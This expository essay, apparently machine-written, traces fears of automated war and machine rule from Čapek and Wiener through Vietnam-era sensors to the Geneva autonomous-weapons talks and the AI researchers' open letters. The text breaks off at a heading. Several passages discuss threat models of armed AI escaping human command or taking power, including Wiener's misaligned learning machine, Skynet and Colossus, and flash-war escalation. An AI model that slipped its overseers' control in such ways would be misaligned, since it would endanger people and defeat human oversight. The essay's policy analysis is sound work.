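# Fears of Automated War and of Rule by Machines, and How They Shaped the Autonomous Weapons Debate

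## What the debate is about and which fears are at issue

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects a target and applies force to it without further human action. Campaigners and newspapers call such weapons killer robots, while diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Governments have been discussing them in Geneva since 2014 and still disagree on whether they need their own treaty or the existing law of war is enough.

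The debate involves two fears, both older than the talks on autonomous weapons. One is that people will hand war over to machines. The other is that machines, or whoever owns them, will rule people. The nickname "killer robots" suggests a metal soldier from a film, an image that fits the second fear better than the first and resembles hardly any real weapon. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it does after launch, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explained in its account of the November 2026 Geneva conference. A remotely operated drone that fires only when its pilot presses a button is not autonomous. Some autonomous weapons contain no artificial intelligence.

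### One munition, three arrangements

Soldiers and lawyers describe a person's part in an attack by saying that the person is in, on or out of the loop. A loitering munition illustrates these terms. It is a small aircraft with a warhead that can circle over an area until it finds a target, then dive on it. Suppose an army sends one against the radar of an enemy air-defence battery. The munition carries a receiver that picks up radar signals, and before launch its crew specifies which frequencies and pulse pattern it should attack, within what area and until what time. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, calls such a set of conditions a target profile. Every weapon that finds and strikes its own targets needs one.

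With a person in the loop, a munition that detects a signal matching the profile sends the position to its operator, perhaps with a picture, and keeps circling. The operator reviews this information and decides whether to approve an attack on that particular radar at that moment.

With a person on the loop, the default is instead to attack. The munition starts its dive as soon as it detects a matching signal, and it hits the radar unless the operator, who is watching, calls it off. Whether she can stop it depends on how many seconds the dive takes and whether the radio link holds, and an enemy with a radar to protect has every reason to jam the link.

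When humans are out of the loop, nobody is watching the weapon, or nobody can interfere. The commander made the last human decision at launch, possibly hours before the strike, by sending a munition into a chosen area, against a chosen type of radar, for a set time. Which radar it hits, and when, depends on which enemy crew happens to switch on its transmitter. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over the law of war, objects to this uncertainty. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know whom or what they will hit, or where and when.

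People decide something in all three cases, but the cases differ in how long before the explosion a person makes the last decision and how much that person knows at the time. The munition's software compares a signal with a list, so it does not "decide" in the sense that a gunner does. In a statement to the Geneva talks, the United States (2020) objected to speaking of such machines as if they were moral agents, arguing that this could suggest that the people who use them bear less responsibility.

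Under the definition that governments have been working out in Geneva, a munition that attacks with its operator on or out of the loop is an autonomous weapon system. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the draft of the expert group that conducts the talks, covers any system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human has set the parameters of the target. In September 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, made two more points, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. First, the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a munition that can be switched between having its operator in, on or out of the loop would count even while its crew leaves it on the setting that waits for approval. Second, the definition applies if officers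 send the munition against any radar of a certain type in a valley, because the software then selects targets within that class. If they have identified a particular formation and send the munition against its radars, they have determined the targets themselves.

Autonomous weapons would be much less controversial if all targets were as easy to classify as a military radar. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts such a radar, which is a military object by its nature and stays one, with a civilian bus that has carried troops for a day. By the time a weapon strikes the bus, it may be carrying civilians again. For that reason, the ICRC would ban only some autonomous weapons. It would let armies use them, within limits, against radars, tanks and warships, but would forbid any that are triggered by the people they strike.

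### Two fears that speakers run together

The fear of automated war is partly that people would no longer make the decisions to kill, and partly that they would no longer set the pace of the fighting. Egypt's delegate expressed the first fear in 2023, after the vote recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, telling the committee that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm human beings. The second is a fear of "flash war", meaning fighting that starts or escalates because automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. For example, one army's radar switches on, the other army's munitions dive on it, and automatic batteries fire back at the launch site, turning a border incident into a battle before either defence minister has had time to respond.

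The fear of rule by machines has two versions. In one, armed systems escape the control of the people who built them. In the other, the systems perfectly obey a handful of people, who can use them to rule everyone else.

Either fear could come true without the other. For example, two states could fight with armies made up largely of munitions like the one above. Each munition would stay within its boundary and profile, and would turn back when headquarters ordered it to. Thousands of people could still die in attacks that nobody had chosen individually, in an exchange too fast for either cabinet to follow. War would then be automated, even though no machine had disobeyed an order. Both governments would remain in office, answerable to the same voters or generals as before, and could bring back human gunners if they wanted to.

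A ruler could equip his police with armed robots and have a small staff of loyal operators approve every shot. Even with a person in the loop and no war under way, he would no longer depend on thousands of policemen who might refuse to obey him. Escape from command does not require automated war either. A state could fight all its wars with human crews and still lose control of a few armed systems guarding its bases, if they stopped responding to orders and nobody could shut them down.

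These fears overlap. A system that has escaped human command also kills without a human decision, and an army that has automated most of its weapons has more weapons that could escape its control. The cases differ in whether the people who gave up the decision to kill can take it back and, in the ruler's case, whether anyone else has a say in how he uses the weapons.

Public appeals rarely separate fears for humanity's survival from the question of who approves an attack. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in 2025 that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm", then said that humans must keep authority over life-and-death decisions. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots quoted both sentences to diplomats as one warning, although only the first is about the fate of the species. The ICRC ends a leaflet on limiting targets, area and duration with a call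 for warfare "governed by humans, not machines", a phrase that could equally describe the fear of a robot uprising. Human Rights Watch (2026) warned of "existential dangers" in a press release that lists unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and missing accountability, which are all serious risks but do not threaten humanity's existence.

These fears call for different remedies. Requiring a person to approve each strike addresses the fear of automated war, at least if that person has time to think. It does not stop a ruler from using robot police, because he can do so while complying with the rule. The Geneva draft of December 2025 partly addresses the fear that weapons will escape command. It asks states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention and that its users can deactivate it in time. These clauses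 are meant to support lawful conduct in war, though an engineer worried about runaway weapons would ask for much the same. The talks mostly leave out the fear of rule by a few because they concern armed conflict. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons built to attack people may come to be used in policing, where human rights law applies. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the expert group's final report dropped the reference to international law as a whole and kept only the law of armed conflict.

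### Who argues, and in which rooms

Only states can make a treaty. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a preparatory meeting held in September 2026. Austria's delegate said there that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and China asked for a next step that everyone could accept. Days earlier, Turkey, which produces armed drones, had told the expert group that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

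Others can only urge governments to act. Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked governments in October 2023 to conclude a treaty by 2026, as Computer Weekly reported, and repeated the appeal in August 2026. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition launched in 2013, has more than 250 non-governmental organisations as members. They want "meaningful human control", which requires a person to really understand and influence each attack. Human Rights Watch helped to found the coalition, so its accounts of the talks, though detailed, come from a party to the dispute. AI researchers have given the campaign technical authority, and thousands of technology specialists have backed the appeals.

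The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the powers that have repeatedly used this rule to block negotiations. By September 2026, on the organisation's count, 76 states wanted to negotiate, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW. Those 70 are a majority of the parties, but a majority cannot adopt a proposal under the consensus rule. The rule also lets reluctant governments influence the text. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) could adopt its report only after changes that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on, including the removal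 of ethical considerations and of any mention of predictability.

The First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee for disarmament, decides by majority. Every UN member has a vote there, and 49 of the 63 drafts that the committee adopted in 2025 went to a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states supported a call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Such a resolution is not binding. The Assembly could also open treaty negotiations of its own, which Stop Killer Robots has proposed as the way around a blocked CCW. The resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined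 it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2013 | Non-governmental organisations launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| May 2014 | CCW states hold their first expert meeting on the subject |
| December 2016 | The CCW's Fifth Review Conference creates the GGE |
| December 2021 | The Sixth Review Conference ends without a mandate to negotiate; the ICRC speaks of missed opportunities |
| October 2023 | Guterres and Spoljaric call for a treaty by 2026 |
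| November 2023 | The First Committee approves its first resolution on autonomous weapons |
| September 2026 | The GGE adopts a set of elements for an instrument, leaving its legal nature open |
| November 2026 | The Seventh Review Conference gives the GGE two more years, without committing to binding rules |

### How a fear can shape a debate

Fear may have influenced the autonomous weapons debate in four ways. First, it can lead governments to take up a weapon sooner than they otherwise would. An early start is weak evidence of this by itself, because the CCW also banned blinding lasers before their use had spread, and that ban did not depend on a century of robot stories.

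Fear of machines taking over can also influence public opinion. The evidence for this has to come from surveys and experiments. A poll in which most people reject killer robots does not show that this fear is the reason, since they may object mainly because they think the weapons will hit the wrong people or that no one will be held responsible afterwards.

The third way is through wording. A fear supplies a frame, a description of the issue that suggests what is wrong and what to do about it, and negotiators then write in its terms. This effect is the easiest to trace because it appears in texts. The First Committee's resolution of November 2025, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), lists concerns that include an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict, all of which are part of the fear of automated war. Shared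 wording can still hide disagreement. Russia also calls human control important but holds that each state should choose what form it takes.

Last, a fear can change the outcome in either direction. It may lead governments to a treaty they would otherwise have avoided. It may also focus attention on a machine that nobody has built, which governments can denounce without giving up any of the weapons they have. Showing either effect requires some idea of how the talks would have gone without the fear, and the consensus rule makes that hard to judge. More than 95 countries spoke in favor of a treaty at the November 2026 conference, but a few objections would have been enough to stop it, however frightened or calm the other countries were.

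## Fears of automated war from the 1920s to the early 2000s

The fear of automated war and the fear of rule by machines both appear in the play that introduced the word "robot". The Czech writer Karel Čapek published *R.U.R.* in 1920, and it opened in Prague the following January. The title stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes artificial workers from synthetic flesh and sells them around the world. Čapek's brother Josef suggested the word "robot", from *robota*, the Czech for forced labour. In the play, human workers riot against the robots, and people arm the robots to put the riots down. Governments then turn the robots into soldiers, and wars multiply. The robots later unite against their makers and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

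During the wars the robots obey orders, and the governments that command them are to blame for the killing. The robots revolt only after one of the company's scientists makes some of them more like people. Čapek also mocked the nationalism of his time through the company's managers, who hope to prevent another revolt by making robots of different nationalities that will hate each other. No government restricted robot soldiers in response to the play, because nobody could build one.

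### Wiener's argument from speed

Forty years later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener made a technical argument for the fear of automated war. He had worked on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, and *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, by Bynum, describes how that work led to cybernetics, the science of feedback in machines and living things. Wiener then decided to give up secrecy for as much publicity as possible, according to a passage from his memoirs quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017).

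In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), Wiener attacked the common belief that a machine can do only what people have put into it and therefore always remains open to correction. His counterexample was a checkers program that compared its wins with its losses and adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer. People might eventually work out why such a machine had acted as it did, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task.

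This delay matters because people can correct a machine only if they know what it is doing. Wiener compared the operator of a very fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who falls over because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. The operator may have an off switch but not realize he needs to use it until it is too late.

Wiener then turned to nuclear war, where he thought people might well use learning machines to program "the pushing of the button". The makers of such a machine would have to train it on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice national survival for "a nominal victory on points", even without rebelling or wanting anything.

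Wiener also feared rule by machines. He wrote that slaveholders wanted slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. As machines improved, he thought, the machine takeover that the Victorian writer Samuel Butler had predicted would come closer. This argument is weaker than his argument about speed, because he did not show that a machine would have wishes of its own, as the clever Greek slaves in his example did. The argument about speed requires only a badly chosen goal and an action that nobody can stop in time. As a remedy, he advised the people who build and use such machines to make quite sure of a machine's purpose before starting it, but he proposed no ban or treaty.

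### Kahn's doomsday machine and the films

In *On Thermonuclear War*, also published in 1960, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme case of a machine that nobody could stop. His "doomsday machine" was a computer connected to sensors across the United States and to a device that could destroy all human life. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the country, the computer would set off the device. An enemy who believed this would have a strong reason not to attack. Kahn described the machine in order to reject it. He argued that a deterrent also has to be controllable, and that a single failure of this one would kill everybody.

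In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), an American general orders a nuclear attack without permission, and the attack sets off a Soviet doomsday machine that nobody can switch off. In *Fail Safe*, released the same year, an electronic fault sends American bombers to Moscow. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is about rule by machines. The United States gives a computer control of its missiles, and the computer joins with its Soviet counterpart and takes over the world.

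Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline as a precaution against accidental war. The Cuban missile crisis had prompted the agreement, and neither of the 1964 films had opened yet.

### The electronic battlefield

During the Vietnam War, critics of automated warfare had an actual system to object to. By 1966 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had lost faith in the bombing of North Vietnam and wanted another way to stop men and supplies from moving south. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), the Harvard law professor Roger Fisher suggested a barrier across Vietnam and Laos, and a group of university scientists known as the Jasons proposed building it from mines and battery-powered sensors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the plan, but McNamara went ahead. In January 1968 the military took the sensors intended for the Vietnamese section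 to defend the besieged base at Khe Sanh, and work on that section never resumed. The Laotian section went into operation and became known as Igloo White.

Aircraft dropped some 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the south. Most detected sounds or ground vibrations. When a truck set one off, an aircraft circling overhead relayed the signal to a centre in Thailand, where two IBM computers matched it to a map. The computers passed data to human analysts, who assigned the air strikes, as the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Construction of the Infiltration Surveillance Center Begins* explains. A forward air controller then normally flew to the place to confirm the target by eye, according to *Cost and Effectiveness of Electronic Sensor and Surveillance Systems*, a 1971 report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting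 Office.

People were therefore in the loop, though they sometimes knew little about what they were attacking. At a Pentagon briefing in February 1971, Brigadier General William Evans explained that the sensors could not locate individual trucks, so aircraft covered the whole zone with area weapons. Wind, thunder and frogs set off false alarms. The North Vietnamese caused more by driving animals up the trail and by hanging buckets of urine in the trees to fool a detector that reacted to sweat and urine.

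The mines were the simplest component and the one that needed no human decision. They went off when somebody came too close, without any analyst or pilot reviewing the target. Aircraft scattered them around the sensors to stop the enemy from retrieving the equipment, and along the approaches to bombed roads to keep repair crews from getting through.

General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam when McNamara was planning the barrier, called it "highly theoretical" then. By October 1969 he was the army's chief of staff and had become an enthusiast. In a speech to the Association of the United States Army, reprinted as *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, he predicted that computers, data links and automated fire control would allow the army to find, track and target an enemy almost instantly. Because nearly every first shot would hit, the army would have less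 need for large forces to pin the enemy down. He said that "no more than 10 years" should separate the country from "the automated battlefield", and he was confident that Americans would welcome whatever could replace "the man" with "the machine". Commanders would still make the decisions with the system's help, and he expected to go on needing skilled soldiers. The Texas Observer (1969) presented a report of the forecast as "Reading for the Thanksgiving season".

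### What the Senate asked

Congress was slow to react, partly because the programme had no budget line of its own. The Oregon Daily Emerald (1972), a student newspaper, dates the first audible dissent in Congress to July 1970. Senator William Proxmire, a Democrat from Wisconsin, warned that month that the sensors could not tell soldiers from women and children, and that air-dropped explosives that killed anyone who came near them might wipe out whole villages. Later that month he asked what the system cost, what it had achieved, whether it would encourage the United States to enter more guerrilla wars, and whether the authorities would use the sensors to watch Americans at home.

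The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Investigation into electronic battlefield program* (1971) records closed subcommittee hearings held on 18, 19 and 24 November 1970. Officers showed the sensors to three senators, one of whom, Barry Goldwater, thought the sensor system might be one of the greatest advances in warfare since gunpowder. The hardest question was how to tell friend from foe. Major General John Deane conceded that the sensors could not do this unless someone listening heard voices and recognised them as the enemy's. He said commanders would have to use their judgement, and that those he had known would not fire if they were in doubt. A major testified that the term "false alarm" had been replaced with "non-targetable activation".

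The Emerald article expressed less faith in commanders. In its scenarios, a programming error destroyed a neutral village, and an automatic system could perceive everything except a flag of surrender. It warned that nobody would know whom the bombs had killed or why the computer had chosen that spot, so only machines could be held responsible. It also argued that the side with the electronics would lose few lives in a war fought largely on screens. Campaigners against autonomous weapons later made similar arguments about civilians, accountability and the ease of going to war.

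The critics had to argue without reliable evidence of how well the system worked. GAO put the cost of the sensor programme at $1.4 billion for the fiscal years 1967 to 1970, less than the Senate subcommittee's $3.25 billion, but GAO had left out the army's tactical data systems and other intelligence equipment. The auditors thought the sensors had probably saved some American lives but could not say how many, and they considered an objective evaluation of the system's effectiveness impossible. The Air Force reported destroying or damaging 20,000 trucks on the trail in the dry season of 1970–71, but Senate staff cited an embassy estimate that all of North Vietnam had fewer trucks than that. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 per cent. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had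 imported, so they may not have been absurd. In 1972, however, North Vietnamese tanks travelled the length of the trail undetected.

GAO left the future of the sensors to Congress and the executive branch as a policy question. Neither set a rule on how much of an attack the armed forces could automate. By the time of the audit, the army, navy and air force had each set up staff to develop sensors for use elsewhere in the world.

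### Strategic Computing and its critics

In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, a plan to spend about $600 million on machine intelligence. The armed forces had paid for much of the field's research since around 1960, but DARPA now tied it to three products: a driverless land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The vehicle was an early attempt at a military machine that could find its own way across country. It was meant for reconnaissance and carried no weapons. In its plan, DARPA also discussed defence against nuclear missiles, where it foresaw almost complete reliance on automated systems because the defence would have to react so fast. Wiener had treated such speed as a reason for caution.

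The main critics within the computing profession were members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces the group to a 1981 mailing list about nuclear war at a Xerox laboratory in Palo Alto. That was two years before President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against Soviet missiles. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, has nonetheless recalled the group as a response to that plan. One founder, Severo Ornstein, had worked on SAGE, a computerised air defence network. The members modelled themselves on Physicians for Social Responsibility, doctors who used their professional standing to oppose nuclear weapons.

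CPSR argued that the government should not develop either of the 1983 programmes because their software would probably contain errors. In internal discussions, often led by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, members asked whether they should instead argue that such work was morally wrong. The technical objection was credible because it came from people who wrote software for a living, but it would no longer apply if engineers solved the problem. The moral objection would apply however good the software became, though programmers had no special authority to make it. CPSR's public case in these early years was mostly technical.

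CPSR's guidelines also limited its influence by ruling out lobbying for particular laws, so its members wrote articles and gave talks. Even so, one major computing conference refused the group a stand, and some members lost opportunities because of their protest, in a field that depended on military money. DARPA gave up the land vehicle at the end of the decade, when the vehicle could follow roads but was still far from being able to cross a battlefield. Slow progress and a tighter budget explain the decision better than the protests do. CPSR turned towards privacy and civil liberties as the Cold War ended.

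### Perimeter, WarGames and The Terminator

While Americans argued about these plans, the Soviet Union was building a system that resembled Kahn's machine. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes this system, called Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985. Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis, and it would then check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for a loss of contact with the military command. If it found both, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. According to Hoffman, who draws on former insiders, Soviet planners considered a version without the officers but rejected it. The popular story of a fully automatic Soviet doomsday machine omits those officers. Perimeter cannot have influenced public fears much in the 1980s, because it became widely known in the West only in 1993.

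The film *WarGames*, which opened in June 1983, has a better claim to have influenced policy. In it, the US military replaces its missile crews with a computer after some of them fail to turn their launch keys in a drill. A teenager breaks into the computer and starts what he thinks is a game, and the computer tries to win it by launching real missiles, much as Wiener had feared. Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016) that Reagan saw the film that month and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General John Vessey, whether anyone could really break into military computers. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and communications.

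Kaplan makes a good case that the film got the president's attention. But it was not the only cause of the directive, because specialists had been warning about computer break-ins since the 1960s, and one of them, Willis Ware, had advised the film's writers. The directive was about keeping intruders, like the teenager in the film, out of computers. It did not deal with automated war, and it left open whether a computer should ever control missiles.

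No comparable account exists for *The Terminator* (1984). In the film, a defence computer called Skynet, which the military has trusted to run its weapons, decides within a microsecond to exterminate humanity, then hunts the survivors with armed robots. Like *R.U.R.*, the story begins with automated war and ends in rule by machines. Newspapers have used pictures of the metal skeleton under the robot's skin to illustrate articles about real weapons. If the film affected policy, it did so through public opinion, where its influence is much harder to trace.

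### Joy's essay and the position in the early 2000s

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and a respected figure in the computer industry, raised the fear of rule by machines in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in the magazine *Wired*. He worried chiefly that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that could copy themselves, so that one accident or one malicious person could do damage on a scale once possible only for a state. He also quoted a passage describing two futures, which correspond to the two versions of the fear of rule by machines. In one, people let machines make all the decisions, and in the other, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else.

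Unlike Wiener, Joy asked for a political limit. He wanted humanity to give up some lines of research, cited the renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent, and called on scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath. The essay was widely discussed, but no government adopted his proposal. The proposal would have been hard to turn into a treaty because it covered whole fields of knowledge with peaceful uses and did not specify weapons that inspectors could count.

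Those who began campaigning against autonomous weapons a few years later could therefore use images that needed no explanation, although most of these images showed machines in revolt. They could also look to computer scientists who had refused military money or criticised military projects, as some AI company employees did after 2017.

No treaty covered automated warfare, but states had restricted one weapon that kills without an operator, the mine. The 1980 mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) allows armies to scatter mines from aircraft only in areas that contain military objectives, and only if they can record the mines' location accurately or fit each one with an effective means of neutralising it. These rules were meant to protect civilians from explosives left in the ground, and governments agreed to them without settling whether a machine may decide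 to kill.

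## The view that armed machines could escape human command

Wiener and Joy each gave their warnings alone, but from 2015 thousands of AI researchers signed similar ones, and specialists in defence and AI safety added their own arguments. Together they make five claims. Fighting may become too fast for people to direct. Automated systems on opposing sides may react to each other and start a war that neither government chose. Cheap weapons may let a few people kill huge numbers of others. Machines do not refuse orders, so a small group could rule through them. Finally, a very capable AI in charge of weapons could take power itself.

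Few people hold all five, and neither the fear of automated war nor the fear of rule by machines needs them all.

| Claim | Fear of automated war | Fear of rule by machines |
|---|---|---|
| Speed pushes people out of decisions | Needs it | Does not need it |
| Opposing systems escalate against each other | Needs it for flash war | Does not need it |
| Cheap weapons let a few people kill at scale | Does not need it, though such weapons would make a war deadlier | Does not need it, though such weapons would help a small group seize power |
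| Machines do not refuse orders | Does not need it | Needs it for rule by a few people |
| A very capable AI could take power itself | Does not need it | Needs it for machines that escape command |

AI researchers have been the strongest proponents of the claim about scale, which mainly concerns massacres by the people who own the weapons. Neither the fear of automated war nor the fear of rule by machines depends on that claim.

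### Speed and flash war

Suppose the crew of a radar-hunting munition takes 30 seconds to check a picture and approve an attack, and the enemy battery needs 20 seconds to shoot the munition down. A commander who waits for approval loses the munition, so he switches it to automatic attack. The enemy commander now has less warning, so he sets his guns to fire automatically too. Each makes the change because his own crew is too slow, though neither has decided that machines should run the war.

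Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) found some support for this in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, a study from RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the armed forces. They changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game so that a company of US troops could fight with remotely operated or fully autonomous vehicles. Opposing players found the remotely operated vehicles easier to exploit. But this result depends on the researchers' assumptions about how the vehicles would perform, since they supplied the combat statistics.

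The time pressure also applies to only some decisions. A battery under missile attack has seconds to respond, but a government considering an invasion usually has days or weeks, and it can keep people in charge of that choice even if it automates the battery. Armies can decline to automate, too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the best-known scientific advocate of a ban, told a House of Lords committee in June 2023 that the slow arrival of autonomous weapons had surprised most people in AI. He attributed this partly to officials' worry about violating the law of war (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

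The idea of a flash war is modelled on a stock market crash. On 6 May 2010 an investment fund's program began to sell a very large number of futures contracts on American shares. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds, prices dropped, and other programs also sold or stopped trading. The Dow Jones index fell by roughly 1,000 points, about 9 per cent, and recovered most of the loss within the hour. US regulators later found that the futures price had stopped falling after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange suspended trading for five seconds.

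*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions "flash wars" among the risks that analysts expect from military AI. Sensors and weapons would react to one another as trading programs do in a stock market "flash crash". An exchange can suspend trading during a crash, but two hostile armies have no authority above them that could suspend the fighting.

The comparison is weaker in another respect. A program can trade the same contract thousands of times in a minute, but an army can fire each missile only once and needs days to bring up more missiles and troops. An automated exchange on a border might therefore end quickly and leave the two governments to decide whether to go on. That decision would still be dangerous, because soldiers would already be dead and neither government would know who had started the fighting. A RAND study for the US Air Force found that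 single technologies typically enable a failure of deterrence but rarely cause it. The researchers thought the risk was greatest where several technologies together aggravated the older causes. If that is right, flash war is mostly a danger between states that are already close to fighting.

The best-known attempt to play out such a crisis is the wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020). Human players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict, and they could choose how much autonomy to give those systems. The speed of the systems led to escalation that the players did not intend. The study also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

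The players had changed the autonomy settings to show resolve, and not only because their crews were too slow. Handing decisions to machines was a threat, much as moving troops to a border might be. The danger is therefore more political than the argument from speed implies, and perhaps easier to negotiate about.

RAND's wargame shows one way a war could escalate by accident, but a single game cannot show how likely that is. Contributors to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, complain that wargames are normally run only a few times, with uncontrolled variables, which would be unacceptable in other sciences. A defender of the method answers in the same magazine that anyone who wants numbers from a wargame has misunderstood it, because its purpose is to give insight into how people make decisions.

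### The open letters and Slaughterbots

Russell and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, announced the first open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. The signatories thought that weapons such as armed quadcopters that hunt for people who fit a description would be feasible within years. They wrote that an arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons. Because the weapons needed no rare materials, the signatories expected them to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists, warlords and dictators through the black market. They also worried that such weapons would turn the public against AI in general. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

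Tegmark (2015) counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other signatories in *Open letter on AI weapons*, the day after the announcement. A later copy distributed by Stop Killer Robots gives 20,171 signatories, of whom 2,981, or about 15 per cent, were researchers in the field. The count reached 34,378 on the host's page, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). The signatories included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Stephen Hawking.

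The text doesn't mention machines taking over, but Hawking had warned about that elsewhere, and reporters connected the two. Agence France-Presse illustrated its report, *No sci-fi joke* (2015), with Arnold Schwarzenegger as the Terminator. It quoted Ricardo Rodriguez, an AI researcher in Buenos Aires, who objected that Hawking believed in an approaching robot apocalypse, though the signatories had not predicted one in the text.

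Company founders signed a second letter in August 2017. IEEE Spectrum's *Industry urges United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons* reported 116 signatories from 26 countries, and *Open Letter to UN*, from Walsh's university, UNSW, later reported 137 from 28. Musk and Hassabis signed again, and so did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies much of modern AI. UNSW described the letter as the first joint position by AI and robotics companies on the issue.

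In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders addressed the diplomats of the CCW, whose new expert group had been due to meet for the first time that week but could not because some states had not paid their contributions. The founders added an argument about speed that the 2015 signatories had left out, warning that wars would run at "timescales faster than humans can comprehend". They also warned that attackers could hack the weapons. In the letter, they asked only that states find a way to protect everyone from these dangers. The demand for a ban was in the accompanying press release, as Fortune (2017) noted.

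Russell still thought that officials had not understood. He told Crowder (2017), of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, about a meeting with a very senior official at the US Defense Department. The official said he had consulted his experts and assured Russell that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet. Russell had never worried about that. He wrote a one-page outline for a film to make his actual worry clear, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the film.

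*Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes, came out in November 2017, during the expert group's first talks. In it, an executive presents a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge, and demonstrates it by blowing a hole in a dummy's head. He promises his audience that they can describe an enemy, release the swarm and "rest easy", according to The Drive's *Slaughterbots short film warns of the dangers of weaponized drones*. Unknown attackers then use the drones to kill senators and student activists. Russell appears at the end and says that the film is more than speculation because it shows the result of combining and miniaturising existing technologies (Common Dreams, 2017). He told Crowder that a wartime crash programme could probably produce such a weapon in less than two years.

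The film's claim is about proliferation. Its drones hit the people someone has directed them to hit, and no machine in it rebels. In 2021 the institute released a sequel about the weapons spreading to any group that wants to kill particular people. Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, acknowledged that some critics had called the original unrealistic.

### How many operators ten thousand weapons need

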